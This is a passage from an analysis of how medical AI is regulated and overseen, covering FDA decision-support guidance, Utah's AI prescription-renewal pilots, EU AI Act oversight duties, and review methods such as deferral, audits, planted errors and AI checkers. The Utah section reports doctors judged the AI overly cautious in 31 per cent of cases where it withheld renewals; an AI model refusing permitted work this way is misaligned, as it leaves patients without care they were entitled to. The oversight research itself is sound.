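The FDA revised its interpretation of these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is guidance and does not bind companies. It issued the revision on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the agency did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size. But the revision keeps many existing policies, and the law firm Covington concludes in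 *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that it is not a fundamental shift towards deregulation. The 2022 version treated programs that give a single recommendation as devices. The FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against these programs if only one option is clinically appropriate and they meet the other criteria.

To let a doctor "review the basis" for a program's advice, the FDA recommends that the developer identify the inputs, describe in plain language how it built and validated the program, summarise the data and clinical studies, and flag any information missing for the individual patient. Most of this is easier to provide than an account of the program's reasoning, and it mainly helps the doctor check the program's record. The agency also wants some information about individual recommendations. In one of its examples,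 a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the test partly because the doctor cannot find out which variables most influenced the advice.

The exemption is sensible because regulators should check the advice that doctors can't, and have less need to check the rest. The FDA does not exempt programs for urgent decisions, because a doctor in a hurry has no time to review the advice and is more prone to automation bias. But even a doctor who has the time and information to check a recommendation may not do it, or may not know enough to spot a mistake.

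### A variant classifier and a language model under the test

A program that classifies variants from a patient's sequencing data fails the first criterion because the FDA counts both a genetic sequence and a file listing a patient's variants as patterns. Software that works out what those variants mean for the patient's health is therefore a device, even if it uses only a few simple rules that any geneticist could check.

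Whether a program counts as a device depends heavily on the form of its data. A program can be exempt if it lists the approved drugs for a result that a doctor types in from an authorised test for mutations in the lung cancer gene *EGFR*, but a program that reads the variant file itself and recommends approved drugs is a device. If a company sold DeepRare, the rare-disease system described earlier, to American doctors, a version that reads the variant file would be a device and a version that uses only symptoms might not be, although the same opaque language model would rank the diseases in both.

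A language model that reads only written notes is therefore more likely to be exempt from regulation. One example of exempt software in the guidance suggests possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. The exemption would not apply if the developer offered the software to patients or for emergencies, so a system for the triage decisions in the Boston experiment would not qualify.

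The developer could provide links to medical literature and a summary of its validation studies to meet the fourth criterion. A doctor could read all of this and still not know why the model ranked one disease above another. Many of DeepRare's diagnoses were wrong even though its references were nearly always sound. The test also depends on what a developer intends its software to do, so it does little to control a doctor who pastes her notes into a general chatbot.

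### Devices that act without a doctor's approval

When no clinician will approve each of a device's outputs, the FDA needs another reason to think the device is safe. In April 2018, it authorised IDx-DR, an autonomous test for diabetic eye disease that Digital Diagnostics now sells. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's retinas, and the system tells them whether to refer the patient to a specialist.

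The evidence came from a trial with 900 patients at ten primary care sites. An independent reading centre judged the same patients using more detailed images. The system exceeded both minimum standards the researchers had set in advance, which were to detect at least 85 per cent of cases and correctly clear at least 82.5 per cent of people without the disease. Testing the system's overall accuracy thus replaced having a specialist check each patient. This worked because the task was narrow and a better test could establish who had the disease.

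FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take, in a different way. Patients report their blood sugar, meals and symptoms by voice or text. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, a clinician first enters a plan for each patient, with the type of insulin, starting and maximum doses, blood sugar targets, the rule for adjusting doses and what to do if blood sugar goes too high or too low. The app then calculates each dose from that plan. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that a language model handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm sets the dose.

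A nurse with the plan and the readings could therefore work out the dose herself. The conversation is harder to check. If the language model recorded a reading of 260 as 160, the algorithm would calculate the dose correctly but from the wrong number.

The FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc on 23 December, and the decision summary lists clinical studies as "not applicable". The company had to show that the app was substantially equivalent to an older insulin program, d-Nav. It submitted software tests, a risk analysis and studies in which patients and clinicians tried the critical tasks. That seems reasonable for a fixed formula within limits set by a clinician, but it is weaker evidence about the app's conversations. The summary mentions a "Conversation Service" but no language model. The 2023 insulin trial described earlier shows that a voice-based system of this kind can work, but the summary does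 not cite it.

The clearance also covers updates, which can make earlier evidence useless. The FDA approved six categories of change in advance, such as adding newly approved insulins or translating the app into Spanish. Each update must pass every automated test, and the dosing logic must stay deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same dose. The company could not use this advance approval to let the language model choose doses.

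### Utah's experiment with prescriptions

Utah is testing more independence for AI by letting the company Doctronic use it to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and contraceptives. The AI cannot start or change a treatment, or renew controlled drugs. The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic if the company follows safety and privacy rules, as *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains.

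Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes a plan to phase out case-by-case review. Doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, after which the AI would renew that class by itself and pass uncertain cases to a doctor. Even if doctors found no dangerous renewals among the 250, the true rate could be as high as 1.2 per cent, by the author's calculation.

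The state has moved slowly. Seven months after the January 2026 launch, doctors were still approving every renewal, and Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported in October that this had not changed. In the next phase, the company would check a 10 per cent sample.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases during the pilot's first five months. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When a doctor wanted more information first, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one doctor thought renewal was appropriate in 97 per cent of the cases where the AI recommended it. Doctors judged the AI's decision overly cautious in 31 per cent of the cases where it did not recommend renewal.

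For every 100 requests, the AI recommended about 72 renewals, and a doctor questioned six or seven of them. In about two cases, neither doctor was satisfied. The AI also held back about nine renewals that a doctor would have allowed.

The 97 per cent agreement rate is biased upward because a second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had questioned. This extra review could raise the rate but not lower it. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, the sample was small, and agreement with a doctor does not show that patients stayed well. Utah has since begun an independent review.

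After about three months, nobody had reported a serious incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

In April, Utah's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of the pilot, which it had learned about only after the launch. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June asking it to press for physician oversight. The state kept the pilot but removed two drugs from the list, and it approved three more pilots in October.

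One of these goes further than renewals. Nolla Health's app photographs a patient's face, grades the acne and chooses among eight creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a doctor checks prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are sent, and for the next 400 within a week of sending them. After that, a doctor checks at least 10 per cent of prescriptions once a month. Each prescription carries a clinician's name although no clinician writes it, which could lead a patient to believe that someone has considered her case. Acne creams are a good place to start because their usual side effects are redness and peeling.

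Federal law remains unclear. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that neither state nor federal law technically allows AI to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. That position is hard to reconcile with the agency's guidance, which classifies software that makes recommendations to patients as a device.

### State laws on insurance decisions

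Several states are stricter when an insurer uses AI to refuse payment for care. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a physician or another competent licensed professional to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. AI may help, but it must use the patient's own history, not only data about groups. Texas prohibits automated systems from making such denials, even in part, and Arizona requires a medical director to review each one personally.

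These laws mostly let insurers approve claims automatically. That makes sense, since a mistaken approval costs the insurer money but doesn't keep a patient from getting treatment, as a mistaken denial can.

A law that requires a doctor to decide does not ensure that she thinks about the decision. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim that a program had marked for denial. Cigna disputed the report. A doctor cannot read a patient's record in that time, so her signature would satisfy a law that required only a doctor's decision, but it would not protect the patient.

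### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Most diagnostic software will count as high-risk, because it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people who oversee it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and notice when it malfunctions;
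- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

A hospital that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 does not require a doctor to approve every output of a medical system, so it does not rule out autonomous devices.

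These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the 2026 Omnibus, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for a separate list of sensitive uses. The existing device rules still apply. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where Article 14 would not apply to them directly, so the duty could change again before it takes effect.

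On a literal reading of Article 14, a reviewer can often do what it requires even if she cannot follow the system's reasoning, because nothing in the list requires her to trace the steps from input to output. Without following the program's reasoning, a geneticist can know that a score of 0.93 counts as moderate evidence, that the program did badly on *IRF6*, and that she may set the score aside.

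Noticing a mistake in a single case is much harder, because a wrong score looks the same as a right one. The power to override a score helps only if the overseer has some reason to use it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that an overseer must be able both to recognize when action is necessary and to take it. Without both abilities, oversight creates an illusion of control, because people are responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

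Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. This is a better standard than a list of abilities, because a hospital could give its radiologists a training course and an override button, and they might still miss almost all of the system's mistakes. They also suggest dividing the work so that a radiologist corrects the report for one patient and developers look for patterns across thousands of patients. Article 14 allows this because it does not require one person to do everything.

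### The right to an explanation in Article 86

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they believe harm their health, safety or rights.

However, this right covers only the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes emergency triage, pricing of health insurance and decisions about eligibility for public healthcare, but not ordinary diagnostic devices. A caller with chest pain could ask what part a dispatch system played in giving her low priority. Article 86 gives her no such right if a network misses a tumour on her scan, although that mistake could harm her just as much.

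Under EU data protection law, people can ask for meaningful information about the logic of decisions made solely by automated means. In 2025, the EU's highest court held that a person must be told, in terms she can understand, which of her data the system used and how, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The rule usually doesn't apply if a doctor reviews the decision. But in an earlier case, the court treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself because the lender relied on it so heavily. The same reasoning might apply if a doctor always accepted a system's output.

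A hospital may be able to comply with these requirements by describing the role an opaque score played in a decision, the evidence behind the score and the other reasons for the decision. It does not have to explain how the score was reached if nobody can.

### Genetic tests and the laboratories that interpret them

In the United States, oversight of genetic-testing software can depend on who runs it. The FDA considers variant-interpretation software that a company sells for diagnosis to be a device. But many genetic tests are services that a laboratory develops and performs itself. The FDA issued a rule in 2024 to regulate these as devices, a federal court in Texas struck it down in March 2025, and the agency withdrew it that September.

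Laboratories still need certification under CLIA, a separate federal law. Inspectors check staff qualifications, quality control and whether a test accurately measures what it is meant to measure. CLIA does not require proof that a result predicts disease, so an inspector can confirm that a laboratory read a patient's DNA correctly without checking whether 0.93 was good evidence that the variant causes illness. The court ruled on tests, so the law is less clear on software that a laboratory writes for its own use.

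AlphaMissense is hard to regulate in this way because its scores are published in a free list. Google DeepMind describes them as research predictions that nobody has validated or approved for clinical use. A laboratory can still look up a score and count it as evidence, and the main safeguard is ClinGen's calibration, which is professional guidance rather than law.

In the EU, commercial software for genetic diagnosis falls into the second-highest risk class for laboratory tests, and an outside body must assess it. Hospital laboratories can make their own tests and software without that assessment if they meet certain conditions. Because the AI Act ties high-risk status for devices to outside assessment, an opaque classifier built in a hospital might be exempt from the Act's human oversight requirements (Article 14), while the same program sold by a company would not be.

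American companies can sell polygenic scores for embryos as laboratory services without showing the FDA that the scores work. In the United Kingdom, clinics may test embryos only for conditions the fertility regulator has approved, and they may not use polygenic scores to choose among embryos.

### The WHO and the UK regulator

The World Health Organization (WHO) cannot bind companies or hospitals, but its 2021 guidance on AI and health has influenced national policies. The guidance's first principle is that people should stay in control of medical decisions. The WHO also calls for AI to be as explainable as possible, with explanations suited to the people receiving them, though it acknowledges that more explainable systems may be less accurate. It proposes a "human warranty", in which patients and clinicians evaluate a system at several points during its development and use, so that supervision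 does not depend on one doctor.

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates AI under its general rules for medical devices, which do not require a clinician to approve every output. In 2021, the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada jointly published ten principles for machine learning. One is that when a person is in the loop, developers should focus on how well the person and the system perform together, rather than on the model alone.

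That principle matters because doctors with AI often do worse than the AI would alone. But it is only a principle, and some software can still enter the British market in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers certify their own products. In 2025, the MHRA set up a national commission to recommend new rules for AI in healthcare.

### What the rules assume about reviewers

Each arrangement depends on a person being able to do something in particular, and each can fail in its own way.

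| Rule | What the person must be able to do | When it may not protect patients |
|---|---|---|
| FDA exemption for decision support | Judge a recommendation from its stated basis | The basis is sound but the recommendation is wrong |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Understand the system's limits and resist automation bias | A wrong output looks like a right one |
| State laws on insurance denials | Make the decision herself | She has a second for each case |
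| Later stages of Utah's pilots | Find problems in a sample | Dangerous errors are too rare to appear in it |
| UpDoc's clearance | Set a safe plan in advance | The plan is unsuitable, or the app records a wrong reading |

The first two rules depend most on people's ability to catch AI errors. In the Pakistani trial described earlier, even physicians trained to evaluate AI output critically did worse when it contained planted errors.

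UpDoc's arrangement is the easiest for a reviewer, because the clinician judges in advance a rule she can understand. This works for insulin because she can write down a safe range of doses and a formula for adjusting the dose within it. No geneticist could write such a formula for a missense variant that nobody has seen before, which is why laboratories turned to an opaque model.

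## Which forms of review work when reviewers cannot follow the reasoning?

When nobody can write a safe rule in advance, as with a previously unseen missense variant, people have to check an opaque system in some other way. Several methods work even when reviewers cannot follow the system's reasoning. They differ in what a reviewer checks, how much time she needs and how well researchers have tested them.

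| Form of review | What a person checks | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own judgement first | The patient or scan, before seeing the AI's answer | A full reading of every case | Mixed |
| Deferral | Cases in which the system reports low confidence | Few cases, but hard ones | Depends on the clinician's accuracy on hard cases |
| Approval of drafted advice | A note and a message, compared with the transcript | About 60% of the time a consultation takes | One trial with actors |
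| Warnings from other models | Mainly the answers with a warning | Little time, but some false alarms | One trial with written cases |
| AI-guided screening | Every mammogram, once or twice | 44% less reading than usual | A large randomised trial |
| Audit | A sample of past outputs, compared with the truth | Tests, follow-up and delay | Few studies compare methods |

### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

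If a doctor records her own diagnosis before she sees the AI's, the AI cannot influence it. The evidence that this improves care is weak, since neither Liu and colleagues' analysis nor Everett's trial found an advantage in answering first.

An independent first judgement is more useful for measuring how often a system is wrong. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of clinical decisions made by AI, reviewers first decide whether a decision contains an error and can write their own correction. They see a model's draft correction only afterwards, so a fluent draft cannot persuade them that there was an error. In a pilot, ten reviewers rated the same 50 errors to show how far they agreed. Hospitals should also measure agreement, because they cannot count mistakes if their reviewers disagree about what a mistake is.

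Reviewers can judge a case independently and still act on the AI's result, as one breast screening study shows. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's score. If the score was above a preset limit, the mammogram went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had found anything. The three readings together did better than conventional reading. No radiologist had to decide alone whether to believe the score, but the clinic had to staff the meetings.

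### Deferring uncertain cases to clinicians

With deferral, the system handles cases in which it reports high confidence and passes the others to a clinician. *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes a version called "human on the loop", in which the AI acts first and staff review selected actions soon afterwards. Cases that meet preset criteria for uncertainty go to a person.

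Suppose a system reads 1,000 scans (the figures here are invented). It reports high confidence for 800 and reads 98 per cent of those correctly, making 16 mistakes. It reads only 60 per cent of the other 200 correctly, making 80 mistakes. If a clinician reads those 200 instead and gets 80 per cent right, she makes 40 mistakes. Her review reduces the total from 96 mistakes to 56, and she reads only a fifth of the scans.

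But scans that are hard for the system may be hard for people too. If the clinician is right about only 55 per cent of them, she makes 90 mistakes and the total number of mistakes rises to 106. A hospital therefore needs to know how accurate its clinicians are on difficult scans rather than on scans in general.

Nobody reviews the 16 confident mistakes. A network can assign high confidence to a scan unlike any in its training data, so the hospital also needs fixed rules for which scans a clinician always reviews. These could include every scan of a child or from a new machine.

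### g-AMIE: the AI asks the questions and a doctor approves the advice

Another option is to let the AI talk to every patient but not advise any of them. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a version of Google's AMIE that asks patients about their symptoms and medical history in a text chat but must not offer a diagnosis or recommend tests or treatment. A second AI agent checks each reply for such advice and rewrites it if necessary.

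After the chat, g-AMIE writes a structured note with possible diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician reads these alongside the full transcript when she has time. She can edit any part of the note, then sends the message or arranges to speak to the patient.

The researchers tested this with actors who played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario ran three times, once with g-AMIE asking the questions, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the two human groups had to withhold advice. Experienced physicians then reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them.

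g-AMIE put the correct diagnosis first in 81.7 per cent of scenarios, according to an automated rating. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants did so in 63.3 per cent and the early-career physicians in 53.3 per cent. Independent physicians also rated g-AMIE's diagnoses higher. Reviewing its work took about 40 per cent less of a physician's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

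The review itself achieved less. The physician's edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 6.7 per cent of scenarios (about four) and made them worse in 21.7 per cent (about 13). The independent physicians approved of the final decision in only half of the g-AMIE scenarios.

The study probably underestimates the clinicians because, as Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge, they were working in an unfamiliar way. But the edits suggest that a doctor's approval can't be relied on to correct the AI's diagnoses. The physician's time would probably be better spent on things she can check, such as whether the note matches what the patient said and whether g-AMIE left out an important question. It covered only 64.2 per cent of the warning symptoms that examiners had listed, though this was more than either human group.

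### Warnings that direct a doctor's attention

A doctor who knew which answers were doubtful could spend more time on those. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of this idea. Seventy-two physicians with AI training each assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

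Half of the physicians also received two prompts. One showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The other showed a rating of the recommendation for each case, as a number and a red, amber or green light, based on the average judgement of three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

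This is one of the few tested remedies for automation bias, and it would cost a hospital very little. But the true benefit could be small, and the trial cannot show which of the two prompts helped. Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. If errors were rarer, most warnings might be false alarms, and doctors might start to ignore them. Other models may also be better at spotting errors planted by researchers than errors that language models tend to make.

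### MASAI: how many radiologists should read a mammogram?

In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and the score determined how many radiologists read it. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that one radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could also see the AI's findings.

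The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 53,043 women in the AI-supported group and 52,872 in the group with standard reading by two radiologists. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about nine in ten examinations in the AI group needed only one reader, which is why the reading workload fell so much.

The main question was whether screening with AI support would miss dangerous cancers, so the follow-up published in *The Lancet* in January 2026 counted interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds. The rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it. The confidence interval was 0.65 to 1.18, according to epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026). AI support could therefore have reduced interval cancers by about a third or increased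 them by nearly a fifth. Even that increase would mean only about 0.3 more per 1,000 women, within the limit the researchers had set.

Screening with AI support found 80.5 per cent of the cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it. Both correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women. In a German study of 463,094 women, screening with AI also found more cancers (6.7 per 1,000, compared with 5.7) without recalling more women for tests, but that study was not randomised.

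MASAI provides the best evidence for any design in the table, in large part because of the task. A radiologist can read a mammogram without the AI, so she can check its answer even though she cannot follow the network's reasoning. A person examined every mammogram, and most missed cancers appeared within two years. A laboratory that scores non-coding variants has none of these advantages.

### Auditing a system against the truth

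Most of the designs so far deal with one patient at a time. An audit instead compares a sample of a system's outputs with evidence independent of the system, such as a biopsy, a functional assay (a laboratory test of what an altered protein does) or the later course of the disease.

Hospitals can start reviewing a system before it affects any patient. In silent deployment, the software runs on current cases and stores its outputs, but clinicians do not see them. TechTarget's *6 clinician training strategies for AI clinical decision support* reports that NYU Langone Health does this for months before it introduces a tool. A silent run shows how accurate the system is on the hospital's own patients, but not how doctors will respond to it.

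Local tests matter because buyers often have little else to rely on. Researchers found evaluations of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions for only three of the 1,357 AI devices the FDA had cleared by December 2025, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*.

Judging readings by later outcomes can overstate the number of errors. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the mammograms of 119 Swiss women who had developed interval cancers and found visible signs of cancer in 37. The other 82 showed nothing that a person could have seen, so counting every later cancer as a reading error would have more than tripled the apparent number of mistakes.

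Some assays can now test thousands of variants of a gene in parallel. A laboratory can compare a predictor's scores with this large body of evidence, which does not depend on other predictors. İlgen and colleagues point out that such assays do not exist for many genes, and that a result may hold only for the gene and conditions tested.

Auditors can also test what a system relies on. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) suggests writing down in advance how a finding should affect a decision, then checking whether the system responds that way. If no guideline specifies which findings matter, auditors can remove test results from the record and see which removals change the decision. If a system still recommends the same operation after they remove a positive biopsy result, it needs investigation, regardless of its written reasons.

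### How much can 300 clean cases prove?

Suppose a hospital audits 300 randomly chosen cases and finds no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors were 1 per cent, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The hospital can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. A rate of 1 per cent would still mean about 1,000 serious errors in a health service that treats 100,000 patients with the system.

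A quick way to get this limit is to divide 3 by the number of cases:

| Audited cases without a serious error | Error rate could be as high as | Errors per 100,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every serious error. If they recognise only half, the error rate could be as high as 2 per cent even if they find none in 300 cases. The estimate is also much less precise for small groups. If 15 of the 300 patients were of West African ancestry, the error rate for patients of that ancestry could be as high as 18 per cent.

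Auditors can find more errors by choosing risky cases, such as those in which a doctor overrode the system. But such a sample will exaggerate the overall error rate unless they correct for how they chose it, so a hospital should also audit a random sample.

### Planted errors

When real errors are rare, reviewers can test an AI system's judgement by planting errors. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) describes a method that uses pairs of cases, in which one case is correct and the other is a copy with a single fact changed. The correct case matters because a system that objects to everything would catch every planted error.

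Lavinda tested ChatGPT's ability to review a chemistry exercise with five planted errors. It found three when she asked for an evaluation, and the other two after she said that a teaching assistant had found something wrong. It also raised unfounded doubts about the correct version. This was a tiny pilot, but larger medical tests have also found problems. Lavinda cites a study by Omar and colleagues in which six models repeated or elaborated on an invented clinical detail in 50 to 82.7 per cent of their outputs.

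Hospitals can test their reviewers by adding known wrong outputs to the queue and removing them before they reach a patient. The share that a reviewer catches gives a rough estimate of *c* in the review formula. If she catches 12 of 20, her true rate could be anywhere from about 39 to 78 per cent. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones, so hospitals should act on a bad result but be somewhat cautious about a good one.

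### Updates and changes in the patients

An audit covers the version of the system the auditors tested. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a mammography program on the same examinations. The older version, which MASAI used, gave the top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer version to 93.5 per cent. Both versions gave it to about 45 per cent of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, the update would send more cancers to two radiologists. A clinic would still need to check how many healthy women also received the top score, since that determines how much its radiologists have to read.

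Researchers at Sweden's Karolinska Institute have developed a framework called AEGIS for deciding whether to approve new versions of a medical AI system. According to Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία*, a new version can receive full approval, conditional approval, referral for clinical review or rejection under preset rules. A separate alarm can signal that the version already in use needs a closer look.

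Performance can also change when the software does not, for instance because a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to treat different patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system may remain accurate overall while it gets worse in one hospital or group of patients. Reviewers therefore need separate results for each group. Getting these results is slow when outcomes take years or groups are small, and *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, lists this among the unsolved problems.

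Hospitals may be neglecting oversight of AI once it is in use. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, reports that none of 12 studies of clinical AI in use described a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing it. The title overstates this evidence, because Yesil does not name the review behind the figure and a hospital may have arrangements that a published study leaves out.

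### AI systems that check other AI systems

People cannot read everything medical AI produces. In Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge*, Sri Adusumalli, a senior information officer at Penn Medicine, says people are "terrible at vigilance" and that there are not enough of them. A second AI system can read every output and pass the doubtful ones to a person.

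Suppose a system makes mistakes in 50 of 1,000 cases. A checker catches 80 per cent of them and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the 950 correct cases. A clinician then has to look at about 88 cases instead of 1,000. Of those, 40 contain mistakes, and the checker misses the other 10 mistakes.

A second checker that caught 80 per cent of the ten remaining mistakes would leave two, and a third would probably leave none. But this works only if the checkers miss different mistakes. If all three learned from the same faulty database, they might miss the same ten, and adding checkers would not help. Language models learn from much of the same text, so their agreement can be weak evidence, as it was for the variant predictors that ClinGen tested.

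A checker that uses different information is more useful than another similar model. A few lines of ordinary code can confirm that the DNA letter at a variant's position matches the reference sequence, which would catch the numbering mistake that AlphaGenome accepted without warning.

Checkers also make mistakes. g-AMIE used a second agent to keep medical advice out of its consultations, but raters still found some in 10 per cent of them. *One note in three* (2026) used an automated checker to look for errors in notes that AI scribes wrote from recorded consultations. An independent clinician reviewed 12 of the checker's findings and agreed with all of them. Because the sample was so small, the confidence interval for agreement starts at 75.8 per cent, so nearly a quarter of the checker's findings could be false. The test also does not show how many errors the checker missed.

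Clinicians need to review a random sample of the cases that an automated checker passed, as well as those it flagged. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 coaching conversations, recommends tracking how often automated and human reviewers agree, and changing the system when clinicians find problems. Rising agreement is a good sign only if the clinicians judge each case before they see the checker's result.

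### Who can stop the system?

Finding a problem protects patients only if someone can act on it. A doctor can ignore one output, but she usually cannot switch the system off for the whole hospital, and she may not know that colleagues have seen the same error. The developer sees more cases but loses money if customers stop using its product.

The hospital should therefore name a person who can suspend the system without the developer's consent. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) recommends that a system have both a clinical and a technical owner, and preset triggers for suspending or retesting it. Setting the triggers in advance makes it harder to explain away bad results. In MASAI, the researchers had such a limit: they would consider AI-supported screening unsafe if it found no more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women. When they checked after the first 80,033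 women had joined, the rate was 6.1 per 1,000.

Suspension can also harm patients if the system is better than what replaces it. The hospital needs a fallback, such as the previous version or doctors who can still do the work unaided. If the doctors have lost that skill, stopping the system would be dangerous, which makes the power to stop it much less useful.

Reviewers could preserve their skill by diagnosing a regular share of cases before they see the AI's answer, and later learning which answer was right. The patient still benefits from the AI, and the hospital gets an independent measure of how accurate the reviewers and the AI are. Trials are needed to show that this prevents deskilling, but it is cheap enough for hospitals to start without them.

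### A review plan for a laboratory

Suppose a laboratory reports 3,000 missense variants a year and wants to use AlphaMissense. The plan below and its figures are the author's own.

1. **Before use.** The director records the program's version, ClinGen's thresholds and any genes, such as *IRF6*, in which the scores will not count. For three months, the software logs scores that analysts do not see.
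2. **For each variant.** Simple code checks the DNA position. The analyst enters the points for family, population and laboratory evidence, and only then sees the score. The software works out the class with and without the score. If the two differ, a second analyst reviews the case and looks for other evidence.
3. **Each month.** A colleague reclassifies 25 randomly chosen variants without seeing the score or the original class. A supervisor also plants two cases with known errors and removes them before any report goes out.
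4. **As evidence arrives.** The laboratory compares scores with new assays and with expert classifications that did not use a predictor. It does this separately for each gene and ancestry group where numbers allow.
5. **After an update.** Staff rerun a fixed set of known variants and list every past report whose class would change.
6. **When to stop.** If assays firmly contradict two high scores in the same gene, the laboratory stops counting scores in that gene and reviews its past reports. The director can suspend the program altogether at any time.

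If one variant in ten needs a second analyst, steps 2 and 3 will require about 600 extra reviews a year. At an hour each, that is roughly a third of a full-time job.

A year of monthly audits would cover 300 variants. Even if the audits found no serious errors, up to about 30 of the 3,000 reports could still contain one. The true number could be higher, because the colleague who reclassifies a variant may make the same mistake as the first analyst. If assays later establish the correct classification for only 40 of the 300, and all 40 reports were right, the error rate could still be as high as 7 per cent.

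Suppose the sick child's variant has four points from other evidence and two from its score of 0.93. The score raises its classification from uncertain to likely pathogenic, so under step 2 it goes to a second analyst, who asks for DNA from both parents. If neither parent carries the variant, the laboratory has new evidence that does not depend on the program. If a healthy parent carries it, the variant is less likely to be the cause of a severe childhood disease, and the laboratory learns this before telling the family that it has found a cause.
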